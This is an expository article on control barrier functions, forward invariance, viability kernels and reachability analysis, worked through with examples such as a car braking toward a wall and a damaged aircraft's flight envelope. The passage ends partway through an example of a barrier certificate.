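# Control barrier functions and forward-invariant safe sets as formal specifications of safe operating envelopes

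## Safe sets and forward invariance

In control theory, a safe operating envelope is a set of states that a system, once inside, never leaves. This property is called forward invariance, or positive invariance. The idea suits machines whose failures take time to develop, such as cars and aircraft, and it turns a loose demand ("the vehicle must not crash") into a mathematical statement that one can prove or refute. Mathematicians have had an exact test for forward invariance since 1942. Engineers have since built on that test with tools such as barrier certificates and control barrier functions. The sign of these functions shows whether a state is safe, and their rate of change shows whether the system will stay safe. AI safety researchers took up these tools because an invariant set supports a claim about every future moment, and one can check that claim without trusting the controller that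 pursues the task. Work on "guaranteed safe AI", which aims to prove mathematically that an AI system stays within a specification, needs such claims.

### A car and a wall

Consider a car driving straight towards a wall. The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the inputs and disturbances still to come, determines how it evolves. For the car two numbers are enough: the distance d to the wall in metres, and the speed v towards it in metres per second. The *dynamics* are the rule by which the state changes,

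ḋ = −v, v̇ = −u,

where a dot means the rate of change per second. The quantity u is the deceleration, and it is the *input*, the thing a driver or controller chooses. The brakes deliver at most u = 8 m/s², a negative u means pressing the accelerator, and once the car stands still the brakes hold it there. A *disturbance* is an influence on the state that the controller does not choose and knows only within bounds or by its probabilities. Water on the road is one.

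The *failure set* contains the states that must never occur. Here these are the states with d < 0, where the front of the car is past the face of the wall. All other states, those with d ≥ 0, form the *constraint set*.

If the car is 20 m from the wall and approaching it at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a crash is already unavoidable, even though d = 20 lies well inside the constraint set. Stopping from speed v at 8 m/s² takes v²/(2·8) metres, which is 400/16 = 25 m at 20 m/s. Even with the brakes fully on from this instant, the car reaches the wall 1.4 seconds later, still moving at √(400 − 2·8·20) ≈ 8.9 m/s.

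Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, calls a state collision-free if the robot touches no obstacle now, and safe only if some admissible control also keeps the robot collision-free for all future time. A collision-free state that is not safe is an inevitable collision state, such as that of the car at (20, 20).

An *envelope* has to leave such states out. For the car, a natural candidate is the set of states with room to stop, d ≥ v²/16. Writing

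h(d, v) = d − v²/16,

the candidate is the set where h ≥ 0, and positive h will mean "safe" throughout. At 20 m from the wall and 20 m/s, h = −5: the car is five metres short. A full definition asks for more than room to stop, however. An envelope is a set, inside the constraint set, in which the operator permits the system to run and in which the available inputs can always keep it. Making that last clause precise is the job of invariance.

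### Forward invariance and Nagumo's theorem

When a system's controller is fixed, so that the input is a function of the state, the dynamics reduce to ẋ = f(x). A set S is *forward invariant* if every trajectory that starts in S stays in S at all later times for which the trajectory exists. Ghorbal and Sogokon (2020), in *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets*, point out that computer scientists call such a set an inductive invariant and use it to prove that a program or machine never reaches a bad state.

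Forward invariance alone does not guarantee safety, because the set of all states is forward invariant and includes failure states such as collision with a wall. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) states that safety follows when a forward-invariant set lies within the constraints. Showing that a set S is safe therefore requires checking that S contains no failure state and that no trajectory starting in S leaves it.

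The containment check is usually simple geometry. The invariance check looks hopeless at first sight, because it concerns infinitely many trajectories over unlimited time, and for most systems nobody can write those trajectories down as formulas. The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo (1942) reduced it to a test on the boundary. In the form that Konda, Ames and Coogan, in *Characterizing Safety*, give for sets described by a function, let S be the set where h(x) ≥ 0, with h continuously differentiable. Suppose that the gradient ∇h (the vector of partial derivatives of h) is non-zero wherever h = 0, and that exactly one solution of ẋ = f(x) starts from each state. Then S is forward invariant if and only if

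ḣ(x) = ∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ 0 at every x where h(x) = 0.

Checking this condition requires the formulas for f and h and the points where h is zero, but not a solution of the differential equation.

At a boundary point, ∇h is perpendicular to the boundary and points into the set, while f(x) is the velocity of the state. Their dot product is non-negative when the angle between them is at most 90 degrees, which means the velocity points inwards or along the boundary. A continuous trajectory can leave the set only through the boundary, where this condition prevents the velocity from pointing outwards.

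This argument doesn't cover the case where ḣ is exactly zero, because a trajectory tangent to the boundary might still curve out of the set. The standard proof handles this case by slightly perturbing the system. *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* (Cohen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method to extend the theorem to sets with infinitely many constraints. It adds to f a small term δφ(x), where φ points strictly inwards all along the boundary. In the perturbed system, h strictly increases at every boundary point, so no trajectory leaves S. As δ shrinks to zero, the perturbed trajectories converge to the true one, which also stays in S because S includes its own boundary. The proof needs a non-zero gradient so that an inward direction exists, and unique solutions so that the perturbed trajectories converge to the trajectory in question rather than another from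 the same starting point.

For the car, the rate of change of h works out as

ḣ = −v + v·u/8.

Under full braking, u = 8, ḣ is zero at every speed, so the envelope passes the test with no margin. A car that starts on the edge stays on it until it stops with its bumper at the wall. With u = 7, ḣ = −v/8, and a moving car that starts on the edge leaves the set. Forward invariance is therefore a property of the set and the controller together.

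### Where the boundary test goes wrong

Authors often quote "ḣ ≥ 0 on the boundary" without the side conditions. Cohen and colleagues observe that many conditions named after Nagumo match his theorem only when the dynamics and the set are regular enough. Two one-dimensional systems show what can happen without this regularity.

If h = −x³ and ẋ = 1, the set where h ≥ 0 is the half-line x ≤ 0, and its boundary is the point x = 0. There ḣ = −3x²·1 = 0, so the test ḣ ≥ 0 succeeds, even though the state moves steadily to the right and leaves the set immediately from x = 0. The test succeeds because the gradient −3x² vanishes at the boundary, which makes ḣ zero there whatever the velocity f. The fault is in the choice of h, since h = −x describes the same half-line but has gradient −1, which gives ḣ = −1, and the test correctly fails.

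Now take the better function h = −x, whose gradient is −1 everywhere, with the dynamics ẋ = 3x^(2/3). At x = 0 the velocity is zero, so ḣ = 0 and the test succeeds again. One solution from x = 0 stays there forever. But x(t) = t³ also starts at zero and satisfies the equation, since its derivative 3t² equals 3(t³)^(2/3), and it leaves the set immediately. Other solutions remain at zero for some time before leaving. The set is not invariant because solutions from x = 0 are not unique. The usual safeguard is to require f to be locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any state f changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. The function 3x^(2/3) violates this requirement because its slope is unbounded near zero.

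The two examples describe the same motion in different coordinates. If x moves according to ẋ = 1, then w = x³ moves according to ẇ = 3w^(2/3). Cubing the coordinate moves the defect from the function h into the dynamics. Konda and colleagues use a mirror image of this pair to show how a comparison argument can fail.

The gradient condition is easy to forget but fairly easy to satisfy. Ames, Coogan and colleagues, in *Control Barrier Functions*, note that an earlier paper stated the field's main theorem without the condition, although the proof relied on it. Bahati, Bena and Ames (2025), in *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments*, build the condition into h. Their four-legged and humanoid robots compute h by solving Poisson's equation over the unoccupied space around them, and a classical result on such equations ensures that h has a non-zero gradient at every obstacle surface.

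For polynomial dynamics, another remedy is to use higher derivatives. Ghorbal and Sogokon describe procedures that check the next nonzero derivative wherever the first is zero. With h = −x³ and ẋ = 1, the first and second time derivatives of h are zero at the boundary and the third is −6, which shows that the trajectory leaves the safe set.

Uniqueness is the harder condition to guarantee, because it can fail when the controller switches abruptly between actions or when the model allows several velocities at the same state. For models that allow several velocities, Maghenem and Sanfelice (2019), in *Sufficient conditions for forward invariance and contractivity in hybrid inclusions*, conclude that invariance depends on how the system behaves just outside the set, not on how it behaves on the boundary or in the interior. Checking outside the set would have revealed the problem in the second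 example, where ḣ = −3x^(2/3) is negative for every x > 0.

### Sets with corners

Most practical sets have corners because several limits apply at once. Suppose the car must also stay at or below 30 m/s. The speed limit and the stopping curve meet at v = 30, d = 56.25, where the boundary has no single perpendicular direction.

The general form of Nagumo's theorem replaces the perpendicular with a *tangent cone*. At a point x of a closed set S, the cone contains the direction z if the distance from x + εz to S, divided by the step length ε, can be made as small as one likes using arbitrarily short steps. Roughly, in the wording of *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020), these are the vectors that point from x into the set or tangent to it. For locally Lipschitz dynamics, S is forward invariant if and only if f(x) lies in the tangent cone at every x in S. At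 interior points the cone contains every direction, so only the boundary matters. Where the boundary is smooth, the cone is a half-space and the condition becomes ḣ ≥ 0 again. At a corner the cone narrows. For a polytope, a bounded body with flat faces, the cone at a vertex consists of the directions from that vertex towards the rest of the body. *Positive Invariance Condition for Continuous Dynamical Systems Based on Nagumo Theorem* (2022) derives explicit formulas for polytopes and several other shapes.

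Instead of computing cones, engineers usually write the set as h₁ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ 0 and so on, and check at each boundary point that ḣᵢ ≥ 0 for every active constraint, meaning every constraint that equals zero there. At the car's corner, full braking keeps the stopping margin constant and reduces the speed, so both conditions hold. This shortcut has its own side condition. Cohen and colleagues require that each boundary point have one direction along which all the active constraints increase.

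Without that condition, the shortcut can fail even when each gradient is non-zero. Let h₁ = y and h₂ = −y − x² in the plane, so that only the origin satisfies both h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ 0. If ẋ = 1 and ẏ = 0, both derivatives are zero at the origin, so the check passes even though the state immediately leaves the set.

### Inputs, disturbances and time steps

So far the controller was fixed. If it has not yet been chosen, the dynamics are ẋ = f(x, u), and a set is *controlled invariant* if some choice of the available inputs makes it forward invariant. The boundary test then requires that, at each boundary point, some available u satisfies ∇h·f(x, u) ≥ 0. These inputs must also form a controller for which the equation still has solutions, which is why Konda and colleagues require the controller to be continuous.

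The car's constraint set, d ≥ 0, is not controlled invariant. At d = 0 and v = 10, the distance shrinks at 10 m/s whatever the driver does, because the input changes the speed, which affects the distance only later. The set d ≥ v²/16 is controlled invariant, because full braking from any state in the set keeps the car in it. This set therefore fully meets the definition of an envelope, as do many smaller sets. The largest controlled invariant set inside a given constraint set is called the viability kernel.

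A set is *robustly* controlled invariant, a stronger property, if at each of its states some available input keeps the system in the set under every disturbance within given bounds. The same input must work for all of these disturbances because the controller acts before it knows which one will occur. Suppose a wet road can reduce braking by up to 2 m/s². The driver can then count on only 6 m/s², so the stopping distance becomes v²/12, and a car at 20 m/s needs 33.3 m instead of 25 m. At that speed, a car 28 m from the wall is inside the dry-road envelope but outside the wet-road one.

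The dry-road envelope had no margin for error, since ḣ was zero on its boundary. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) addresses this with a strict form of Nagumo's theorem. It replaces the tangent cone with a smaller one, whose directions still point into the set after a slight error. If f meets this stricter condition, trajectories stay in the set under small enough perturbations of f.

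Robust safety can also be impossible. Suppose a drone can move at up to 1 m/s in a corridor 20 m wide, and the wind can push it at up to 1.5 m/s. If the wind blows at full strength toward one wall, the drone drifts toward it at 0.5 m/s or more, so even from the middle it can be forced out within 20 seconds. The wind can also force it out of any smaller region in the corridor. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) analyses when the constraint set of a linear system contains no robustly invariant set, so that no control policy can guarantee safety.

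For digital controllers, which act at intervals, the dynamics take the form x⁺ = f(x, u), where x⁺ is the state at the next step. In discrete time, a set S is controlled invariant if for every x in S some available u puts x⁺ in S. For the robust version, *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (2025) requires that x⁺ lie in S for every disturbance within the bounds. The definition is simpler than its continuous counterpart, but it has to be checked at every state, not only on the boundary, because even a state deep inside S can leave it in one step.

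Surprisingly, a controller that acts less often can have a larger safe set. *On Sampling Time and Invariance* (Schutz, Vallon and colleagues, 2025) studies an object on a line whose position and velocity must stay between −10 and 10 and whose acceleration the controller sets between −10 and 10. The paper computes the largest controlled invariant set for steps of 0.5 seconds and 1.5 seconds, and the set for 1.5 seconds is larger.

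This happens because the slow model misses violations between samples. An object at position 9, moving outwards at 7.5 under full reverse acceleration, is back at position 9 after 1.5 seconds, moving inwards. Both samples are acceptable, but the object reached 11.8 between them. With steps of 0.5 seconds, the next sample is at 11.5, which is a violation. Schutz and colleagues correct the definition by holding the input for several short steps and requiring every intermediate sample to lie in the set. The safe sets then shrink, as expected, when the controller acts less often. Schutz and colleagues also treat the discrete model's errors as a bounded disturbance to cover the times between samples.

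### Invariance, stability and alarm limits

People easily confuse invariance with stability, which engineers have worked on far more. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it and converge to it. Ames and colleagues relate the contrast to Leslie Lamport's 1977 distinction for programs between safety, which means that bad things do not happen, and liveness, which means that good things eventually do. In this sense, invariance is a safety property and asymptotic stability is a liveness property.

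Stability and forward invariance do not imply each other. A stable controller that eventually brings the car to rest two metres short of the wall can still crash it by first overshooting that point by three metres. Conversely, Konda and colleagues give the example of the system ẋ = x with the set x ≥ 0. No trajectory that starts in the set ever leaves it, but one that starts at −0.01 diverges to minus infinity. Invariance does not restrict what happens to trajectories that start outside the set, which matters if measurement errors can put the system there.

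Stability theory supplies invariant sets through Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function measures something like the energy left before the system settles. It never increases along trajectories, so the states below any given energy level form an invariant set. Ames and colleagues consider this too restrictive as a general route to safety because it also makes the set below every lower level invariant. A car under such a rule could never move further from its resting point, as measured by this energy, even if it would stay well inside the safe set.

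An alarm limit set at a fixed distance cannot be right at every speed. Suppose that the car sounds a warning at 25 m from the wall. At 20 m/s, that is the last moment to brake. At 30 m/s, the car needs 56 m to stop, so the warning comes about 31 m too late. At 5 m/s, the car needs only 1.6 m, and the warning is a nuisance. Checking whether h(d, v) ≥ 0 also uses only the present state and takes no more computation, but the boundary of the set was drawn to account for the dynamics and the strength of the brakes. The present state is therefore enough to determine what is still possible later. The check only gives a warning, however, and invariance also requires that something apply the brakes on the boundary.

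### From Nagumo to Blanchini

Nagumo published his theorem in German in the *Proceedings of the Physico-Mathematical Society of Japan*. His original result was a little more general than the modern version. As Ghorbal and Sogokon note, it did not assume unique solutions and concerned weak invariance, where at least one trajectory from each starting point stays in the set. The half-line x ≤ 0 is weakly invariant under ẋ = 3x^(2/3), because a solution that reaches zero can stay there, so it is not a counterexample to the original theorem.

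Nagumo's theorem appeared in German in a wartime Japanese journal, where it was perhaps easy to miss, and other mathematicians rediscovered it. Jean-Michel Bony did so in 1969 while working on partial differential equations. His condition is that the velocity never has a positive component along an outer normal, a direction in which a ball can touch the set from outside at a single point. In 1970, Haïm Brezis gave a characterisation based on the distance to the set after a short step along the velocity. By 1999, when Blanchini surveyed the subject in *Set invariance in control* (*Automatica*), invariance had a substantial literature within control engineering. Later authors still refer readers to the survey for its list of rediscoveries. In the view of Ames and colleagues, the inventors of barrier certificates in the 2000s also seem to have rediscovered Nagumo's condition independently.

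Viability theory had meanwhile extended the study of invariance to systems with inputs. This changed the question from whether a given controller keeps the system in a given set to from which states some controller can do so.

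## Viability kernels: states from which failure can still be avoided

In the mid-1970s the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began to develop viability theory, the study of systems that must stay within limits as they change. He had populations and economies in mind as much as machines. The theory's central object, described in his *Viability Theory* (1991), is the *viability kernel* of a constraint set K. It contains every state in K from which at least one trajectory, under some choice of the available inputs, stays in K forever. The kernel may be all of K, or it may be empty, in which case the system eventually fails whatever inputs are chosen.

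The kernel is controlled invariant because every state on a trajectory that stays in K forever is itself the start of such a trajectory, and so belongs to the kernel. It is also the largest controlled invariant subset of K, because any state in such a subset can be kept in K forever and so belongs to the kernel. However, the definition lets each starting state have its own schedule of inputs, and these schedules need not combine into a continuous controller, which Konda and colleagues require.

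For the car approaching a wall, K is the set d ≥ 0 and the brakes deliver at most 8 m/s². After t seconds the speed is at least v − 8t, whatever the driver does. By the time v/8, the car has therefore covered at least

v·(v/8) − ½·8·(v/8)² = v²/(2·8)

metres. If the wall is closer than that, a crash is certain. If it is not, full braking stops the car in time. The kernel is therefore d ≥ v²/(2·8), the same set that served above as a candidate for an envelope, and no larger envelope exists.

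A state is in the viability kernel if the driver could avoid the wall from there, whether or not the driver does. Aubin's theory defines a stricter set, the invariance kernel, which contains the states from which every choice of inputs is safe. The car's invariance kernel is empty, since a driver who keeps accelerating hits the wall from any distance.

The set of states outside the viability kernel has several names. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "losing set", and *Safe Value Functions* (2021) uses "unviability kernel". The reachability literature mostly uses "backward reachable tube" of the failure set.

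### Deleting the states with no safe successor

The car's kernel came from a formula for the stopping distance, but most systems have no such formula. When the number of states is finite, a simple procedure can find the kernel. It starts with the whole constraint set and deletes every state from which no available input leads to a state still in the set. It then repeats this step with the smaller set until a round deletes nothing.

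A car drives on a road divided into cells. Its speed s is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and it has d free cells ahead of it, from 0 to 9, which makes 40 states. In each step the driver changes the speed by at most 1, and the car then moves forward a number of cells equal to its new speed. It crashes if that number is greater than d.

A car at speed 3 can slow only to 2, so it must move at least two cells and crashes at once if fewer than two are free. A car at speed 2 must move at least one cell, so it crashes at once if none is free. Round one therefore deletes the states (s, d) = (2,0), (3,0) and (3,1).

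The state (3,2) survives the first round because the car can slow to 2, use both cells and reach (2,0) without crashing. Round two deletes (3,2), because the first round deleted (2,0) and every other option from (3,2) hits the wall. Round three deletes nothing, because the car can avoid a crash from every remaining state. From (3,3), for example, it can move to (2,1), then to (1,0), and then stop at (0,0).

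| | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| s = 1 | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| s = 2 | round 1 | kept | kept | kept |
| s = 3 | round 1 | round 1 | round 2 | kept |

The 36 remaining states are the kernel. For s ≥ 1 they satisfy d ≥ s(s−1)/2, which is the number of cells a car covers while it slows through s−1, s−2 and so on down to zero.

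The procedure never deletes a viable state, because a state deleted in round k leads to a crash within k steps whatever inputs the driver chooses. Every state that remains when the procedure stops is viable, because it has a successor that also remains, so the driver can move from one to the next forever. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, states the rule for systems with random transitions, where an action counts as safe only if every successor with non-zero probability is still in the set. The procedure takes at most as many rounds as there are states, since every round but the last deletes at least one.

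The kernel is the *largest* set that the deletion rule leaves unchanged. The deletions start from the full constraint set because the rule also leaves the empty set unchanged, so a procedure that started from the empty set could stop immediately with a correct but useless answer.

A system with continuous states has infinitely many of them, so the procedure may never end. Kresse and colleagues point out that computing the losing set exactly is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching. Practical methods approximate the losing set.

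### The safety value function

Deletion sorts states into two classes and gives no indication of how close a state lies to the dividing line. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the standard method for continuous systems, assigns each state a number instead. Let l(x) be the margin to failure at state x, positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. For the car, l is simply the distance d. The *safety value function* is

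V(x) = max over policies of ( min over times t ≥ 0 of l(x(t)) ).

The inner minimum is taken over time and gives the value at the worst moment of a trajectory. The outer maximum is taken over policies and gives the best worst-moment value that any policy can achieve. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance with a Control-Constrained Formulation* (2024) defines the function this way over a finite horizon, but with a supremum instead of a maximum in case no policy attains the best value.

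The car comes closest to the wall when it stops, and full braking makes that final gap as large as possible, so V(d, v) = d − v²/16. This safety value function is the same as the function h from the previous section.

The viability kernel is the set of states where V ≥ 0. From a state in the kernel, some policy keeps the margin non-negative at all times, so V ≥ 0. If V is positive, some policy keeps the margin positive throughout, so the state is viable. When V = 0, a sequence of ever better policies might approach a worst margin of zero without any of them reaching it, but standard assumptions on the dynamics and inputs rule this out.

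Computing V from the definition would mean comparing every policy over all time. Richard Bellman's principle of dynamic programming avoids this. The worst margin from now on is the smaller of the margin now and the worst margin from the next state on, and the controller chooses the next state to make the latter as large as possible:

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

Repeatedly applying the right-hand side, starting from V₀ = l, solves the equation. On the grid car, with d as the margin and negative d for cells past the wall, the value at (3,2) goes from 2 to 0 to −1 and then stays there. It becomes negative in round two, when the deletion procedure removed that state. In general, the states with a non-negative value after k rounds are exactly those that remain after k rounds of deletion. The starting point matters here too, because the equation has spurious solutions. Any constant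 below the lowest possible margin satisfies it, and with that solution every state would be classified as doomed.

In continuous time the Bellman equation becomes a partial differential equation with a side condition:

min{ ∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V·f(x, u), l(x) − V } = 0,

where V equals l at the end of the horizon. Neither term may be negative, and at least one must be zero. If V is less than l, the worst moment still lies ahead, and V stays constant along the best trajectory until that moment arrives. If V equals l, the worst moment is now. The car shows both cases. While it moves, the first term is −v + uv/8, whose maximum is zero, at u = 8. Once it stands still, V = l = d. The maximising input is also the safest action at that state, so a solver that has found V has found a fallback policy along with it.

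V often has kinks where the best policy switches from one manoeuvre to another, such as from swerving left to swerving right. The gradient does not exist at these kinks, so mathematicians use a generalised notion of solution, the viscosity solution, which still picks out the right function.

The horizon has to be long enough for the car to stop. With a horizon of one second, the car at 20 m and 20 m/s has a value of +4, because after a second of full braking it is still 4 m from the wall. With a horizon of 2.5 seconds, the value is −5. A car at 30 m/s takes 3.75 seconds to stop, so if the car never goes faster than that, extending the horizon beyond 3.75 seconds doesn't change the value. In many problems, the set of unsafe states similarly stops growing beyond some horizon, and the value function then holds for all time. *DualGuard MPPI* (2025) relies on this convergence. Solvers usually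 store V on a grid of states, which takes exponentially more computation as the number of state variables grows, as *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) notes. Neural networks can replace the grid, but they are less exact.

### A game against the disturbance

So far the controller has had the system to itself. Reachability analysis treats a disturbance as an opponent in a zero-sum game, in which the controller tries to maximise the worst margin and the disturbance tries to minimise it. With w for the disturbance, the Bellman equation becomes

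V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }.

The controller chooses its input first, and the disturbance then takes the worst possible value for that input. Continuous time requires a more careful rule about what information each input can depend on. *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications* (Mballo, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) lets the wind depend on the pilot's current input but not on future inputs. The set V ≥ 0 is still a viability kernel, as *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) proves, but it now contains only states from which the controller can avoid failure under the worst disturbance.

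A stronger opponent can only shrink it. On the wet road of the previous section, the stopping distance grows from v²/16 to v²/12:

| Speed | Distance needed, dry road | Distance needed, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.25 m | 8.3 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 33.3 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.25 m | 75 m |

The loss can be much larger on the grid. Suppose ice can cancel the driver's change of speed in any step. In the worst case it does so in every step, and a moving car keeps its speed until it hits the wall. The deletion procedure now takes ten rounds and leaves only the ten states with s = 0.

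This result may be right for a worst case, but it would make driving impossible. If ice can prevent braking for only one step, the condition is d ≥ s(s+1)/2, which requires 1, 3 and 6 free cells at speeds 1, 2 and 3, instead of the 0, 1 and 3 required without ice. The lost braking step adds s cells to the requirement. The state also needs a third component to record whether the ice has already occurred, which doubles the number of states from 40 to 80. Any limit on the total amount of disturbance enlarges the state in this way.

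Engineers use the same game to model uncertainty about the system itself. In *Robust maneuvering envelope estimation based on reachability analysis*, Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues computed the range of airspeeds and flight-path angles from which a 120-tonne airliner could return to steady flight within two seconds. They let an opponent choose the aircraft's aerodynamic coefficients within 10% of the estimated values, then within 20%, and the envelope shrank each time. This assumption is cautious because a damaged wing's lift coefficient may be unknown, but it does not change from moment to moment in whatever way hurts the pilot most.

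### Safe now, viable and recoverable

A state can be safe now without being viable, such as (3,2) on the grid. Another of Aubin's constructions, the *capture basin*, concerns whether a system can return to normal operation, not just stay safe. The capture basin of a target set C within K contains the states from which some trajectory reaches C in finite time and stays in K until it does. Unlike the kernel computation, which removes states, this one starts with the target and repeatedly adds states in K from which some input leads into the set found so far.

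If the target is normal operation, a state is *recoverable* when it lies in the target's capture basin. The target has to be chosen carefully because the definition doesn't restrict what happens after the system reaches it. If "normal operation" for the grid car meant a speed of 3, then (3,2) would count as recovered, one step before an unavoidable crash. The target should therefore contain only states from which normal operation can continue, which makes it a viability kernel for stricter constraints. All recoverable states are then viable, though some viable states are not recoverable.

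A satellite makes observations and fails if its battery charge falls below zero. An hour of observation uses 3 units of charge, and an hour of idling gains 1. The charge is now 2, too little for an observation. The satellite can idle for an hour, observe, and then keep observing once every four hours for as long as it lasts.

Suppose damage to a solar panel reduces the hourly gain from idling to zero. The satellite can still survive forever at a charge of 2, but only if it never observes again. With the charge as the margin, V = 2 both before and after the damage, so the safety value function is the same for a satellite that is waiting to resume its task and one that can never resume it. A larger reserve would only postpone the problem. From a charge of 7, the damaged satellite can make two observations, and then it must idle forever at a charge of 1.

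Refining V would not fix this, because V covers survival but not recovery. Covering recovery as well requires specifying a second set and computing a second basin. Ecologists did something similar when they used viability theory to define resilience. In a 2004 study of lakes polluted by phosphorus, Sophie Martin defined a system's resilience as the inverse of the cost of restoring a property destroyed by a disturbance. If no policy can restore the property, the cost is infinite and the resilience is zero.

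That definition treats the loss of the desired property as bad but not final, so it needs two constraint sets, one for normal conditions and a wider one for conditions that the system can survive. Mballo and colleagues use such a pair for an aircraft that has lost its engines. No input can keep it in the air, so they look for the states from which it can still reach a safe touchdown. Airspeeds between 66 and 79 m/s are normal. The wider range from 61 to 84 m/s is allowed, but time outside the normal range uses up a fixed budget, and the state includes how much of that budget remains.

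At an altitude of 30 m, every state from which the simulated aircraft could land safely had an airspeed outside the normal range. A rule that forbade all departures from normal airspeeds would have classed the aircraft as lost in every one of these states. Drawing the constraint set too tightly can therefore also cause accidents, and this mistake is easy to make when the limits come from a manual for normal flight.

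### The flight envelope of a damaged aircraft

The conventional flight envelope charts permitted airspeeds and altitudes, or speeds and loads, and covers only steady or nearly steady flight. Loss of control in flight accounted for as much as 23% of catastrophic aircraft accidents between 2006 and 2015, according to *Effects of Structural Failure on the Safe Flight Envelope of Aircraft* (Nabi, Lombaerts and colleagues, 2018). The paper computes a dynamic envelope to find where control is still possible for a Cessna Citation II, a small business jet, with its tail intact and with parts of the tail missing.

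The computation starts with the trim states, in which the forces and moments balance and the aircraft flies steadily. It then finds the set of states from which the aircraft can return to trim within a second and the set of states it can reach from trim within a second. The safe flight envelope is the intersection of these two sets. Lombaerts and colleagues call the first set the "survivable" envelope, since an aircraft thrown out of trim by damage or turbulence needs only to be able to return to trim.

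For motion in the vertical plane, Nabi and colleagues used three state variables: the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the pitch angle and the pitch rate. The inputs were the elevator and the flaps, and the thrust varied to keep the airspeed constant. They solved the Hamilton-Jacobi equation on a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 points. They considered a complete treatment of an aircraft's fast motions infeasible because it would have needed nine state variables.

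The envelope of the intact aircraft grew almost linearly with speed between Mach 0.2 and Mach 0.4 and shrank almost linearly with altitude. After the aircraft lost its whole tail, including the elevator, the reachable sets shrank to 0.11% of the grid points, or about 1,100 out of a million. Even this figure is generous, because the tailless aircraft had so few trim states that Nabi and colleagues relaxed the definition of trim to include states in which the aircraft was slowly accelerating.

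The results were intended for an onboard database of precomputed envelopes for common kinds of damage, and the aircraft would interpolate between them in flight. In tests with two new flight conditions and two new degrees of damage to the vertical tail, interpolation predicted the number of grid points in each reachable set to within 7%. That is encouraging, although sets of the same size can have different shapes.

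The envelope was computed over a horizon of only one second. In a companion calculation for sideways motion, the reachable set was still growing linearly as the horizon increased from half a second to one second, so a state outside the envelope may be one from which recovery takes longer than a second.

Some states inside the envelope are doubtful too. In one simulated recovery, the nose began 31 degrees above the horizon, and the flaps and elevator jumped to new random positions every tenth of a second until the aircraft reached trim. Nabi and colleagues concede that a pilot may be unable to fly such manoeuvres, and that some of the trajectories pass through states outside the aircraft's structural limits. This can happen because their backward reachable set includes every state from which the aircraft can get to trim, whereas a capture basin includes only those from which it can do so while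 staying within its constraints. They propose adding the speed of the actuators and a model of the pilot, both of which would make the envelope smaller.

### Operating at the edge

The strongest argument for computing the whole kernel is that it allows the fewest interventions. Suppose a supervisor overrides the driver only when the driver's next action would take the car out of the kernel. Any supervisor that guarantees safety has to block that action, because failure is unavoidable afterwards. It never needs to block any other action, because failure can still be avoided. A supervisor that used a smaller set would block some of these safe actions too. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) describes V as the least conservative certificate that a controlled system can have.

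This supervisor also lets the driver reach the edge of the kernel, where only the safest input is viable. On the grid, a car at (2,9) can viably slow down, hold its speed or accelerate, but a car at (2,1) has to slow down. If the brakes of the continuous car deliver 7.5 m/s² instead of the 8 in the model, a shortfall of about 6%, a car that starts braking 25 m from the wall at 20 m/s hits it at √(400 − 2·7.5·25) = 5 m/s, or 18 km/h. A delay of a tenth of a second before braking adds 2 m to the stopping distance. The kernel is the largest safe set for the model, and at its edge any optimistic error in the model leads to failure.

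Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, measure a state's robustness by the number of viable actions it offers. They trained policies by reinforcement learning, with a bonus for choosing actions more randomly. Few actions are viable near the edge of the kernel, so a policy that must avoid failure can't act very randomly there and earns less of the bonus. In a small grid world with a cliff, the policy's preferred route moved away from the cliff as they increased the bonus. The policy became more robust to errors in carrying out its actions, but took longer to reach the goal.

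One can also compute the kernel for a stronger disturbance than expected, but a supervisor that always allowed for a wet road would intervene earlier than necessary on dry days. A third option keeps the large set but intervenes gradually. Choi (2023), in *Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear System Safety Control*, contrasts a supervisor that does nothing until the boundary and then stops the system hard with one that brakes it smoothly on the approach. Smooth braking gives up some freedom inside the kernel, but it tests whether the brakes work as modelled before the system reaches the boundary.

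## Barrier certificates: proofs that a system never reaches failure

The viability kernel describes what some controller could achieve, but often the controller already exists, and the engineer wants to know whether the system ever reaches failure from its actual starting states. Simulation can't settle this, because there are infinitely many starting states and the runs have no end time. In *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004) proposed using a single function of the state, a *barrier certificate*, whose signs and rate of change rule out failure.

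### Three conditions and a short proof

With the controller fixed, the dynamics are ẋ = f(x). A continuously differentiable function h is a barrier certificate if

- h(x) ≥ 0 at every initial state,
- h(x) < 0 at every failure state, and
- ḣ(x) = ∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ 0 at every state.

The original paper uses the opposite sign: its function B is −h, which is positive on failure states and never rises.

Along any trajectory from an initial state, h starts at zero or above and never decreases, so it never becomes negative. Since h is negative at every failure state, the trajectory never reaches one. If a disturbance acts on the system, the same proof holds provided the third condition is met for every disturbance within the bounds.

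As an example, the equations

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ − x₂

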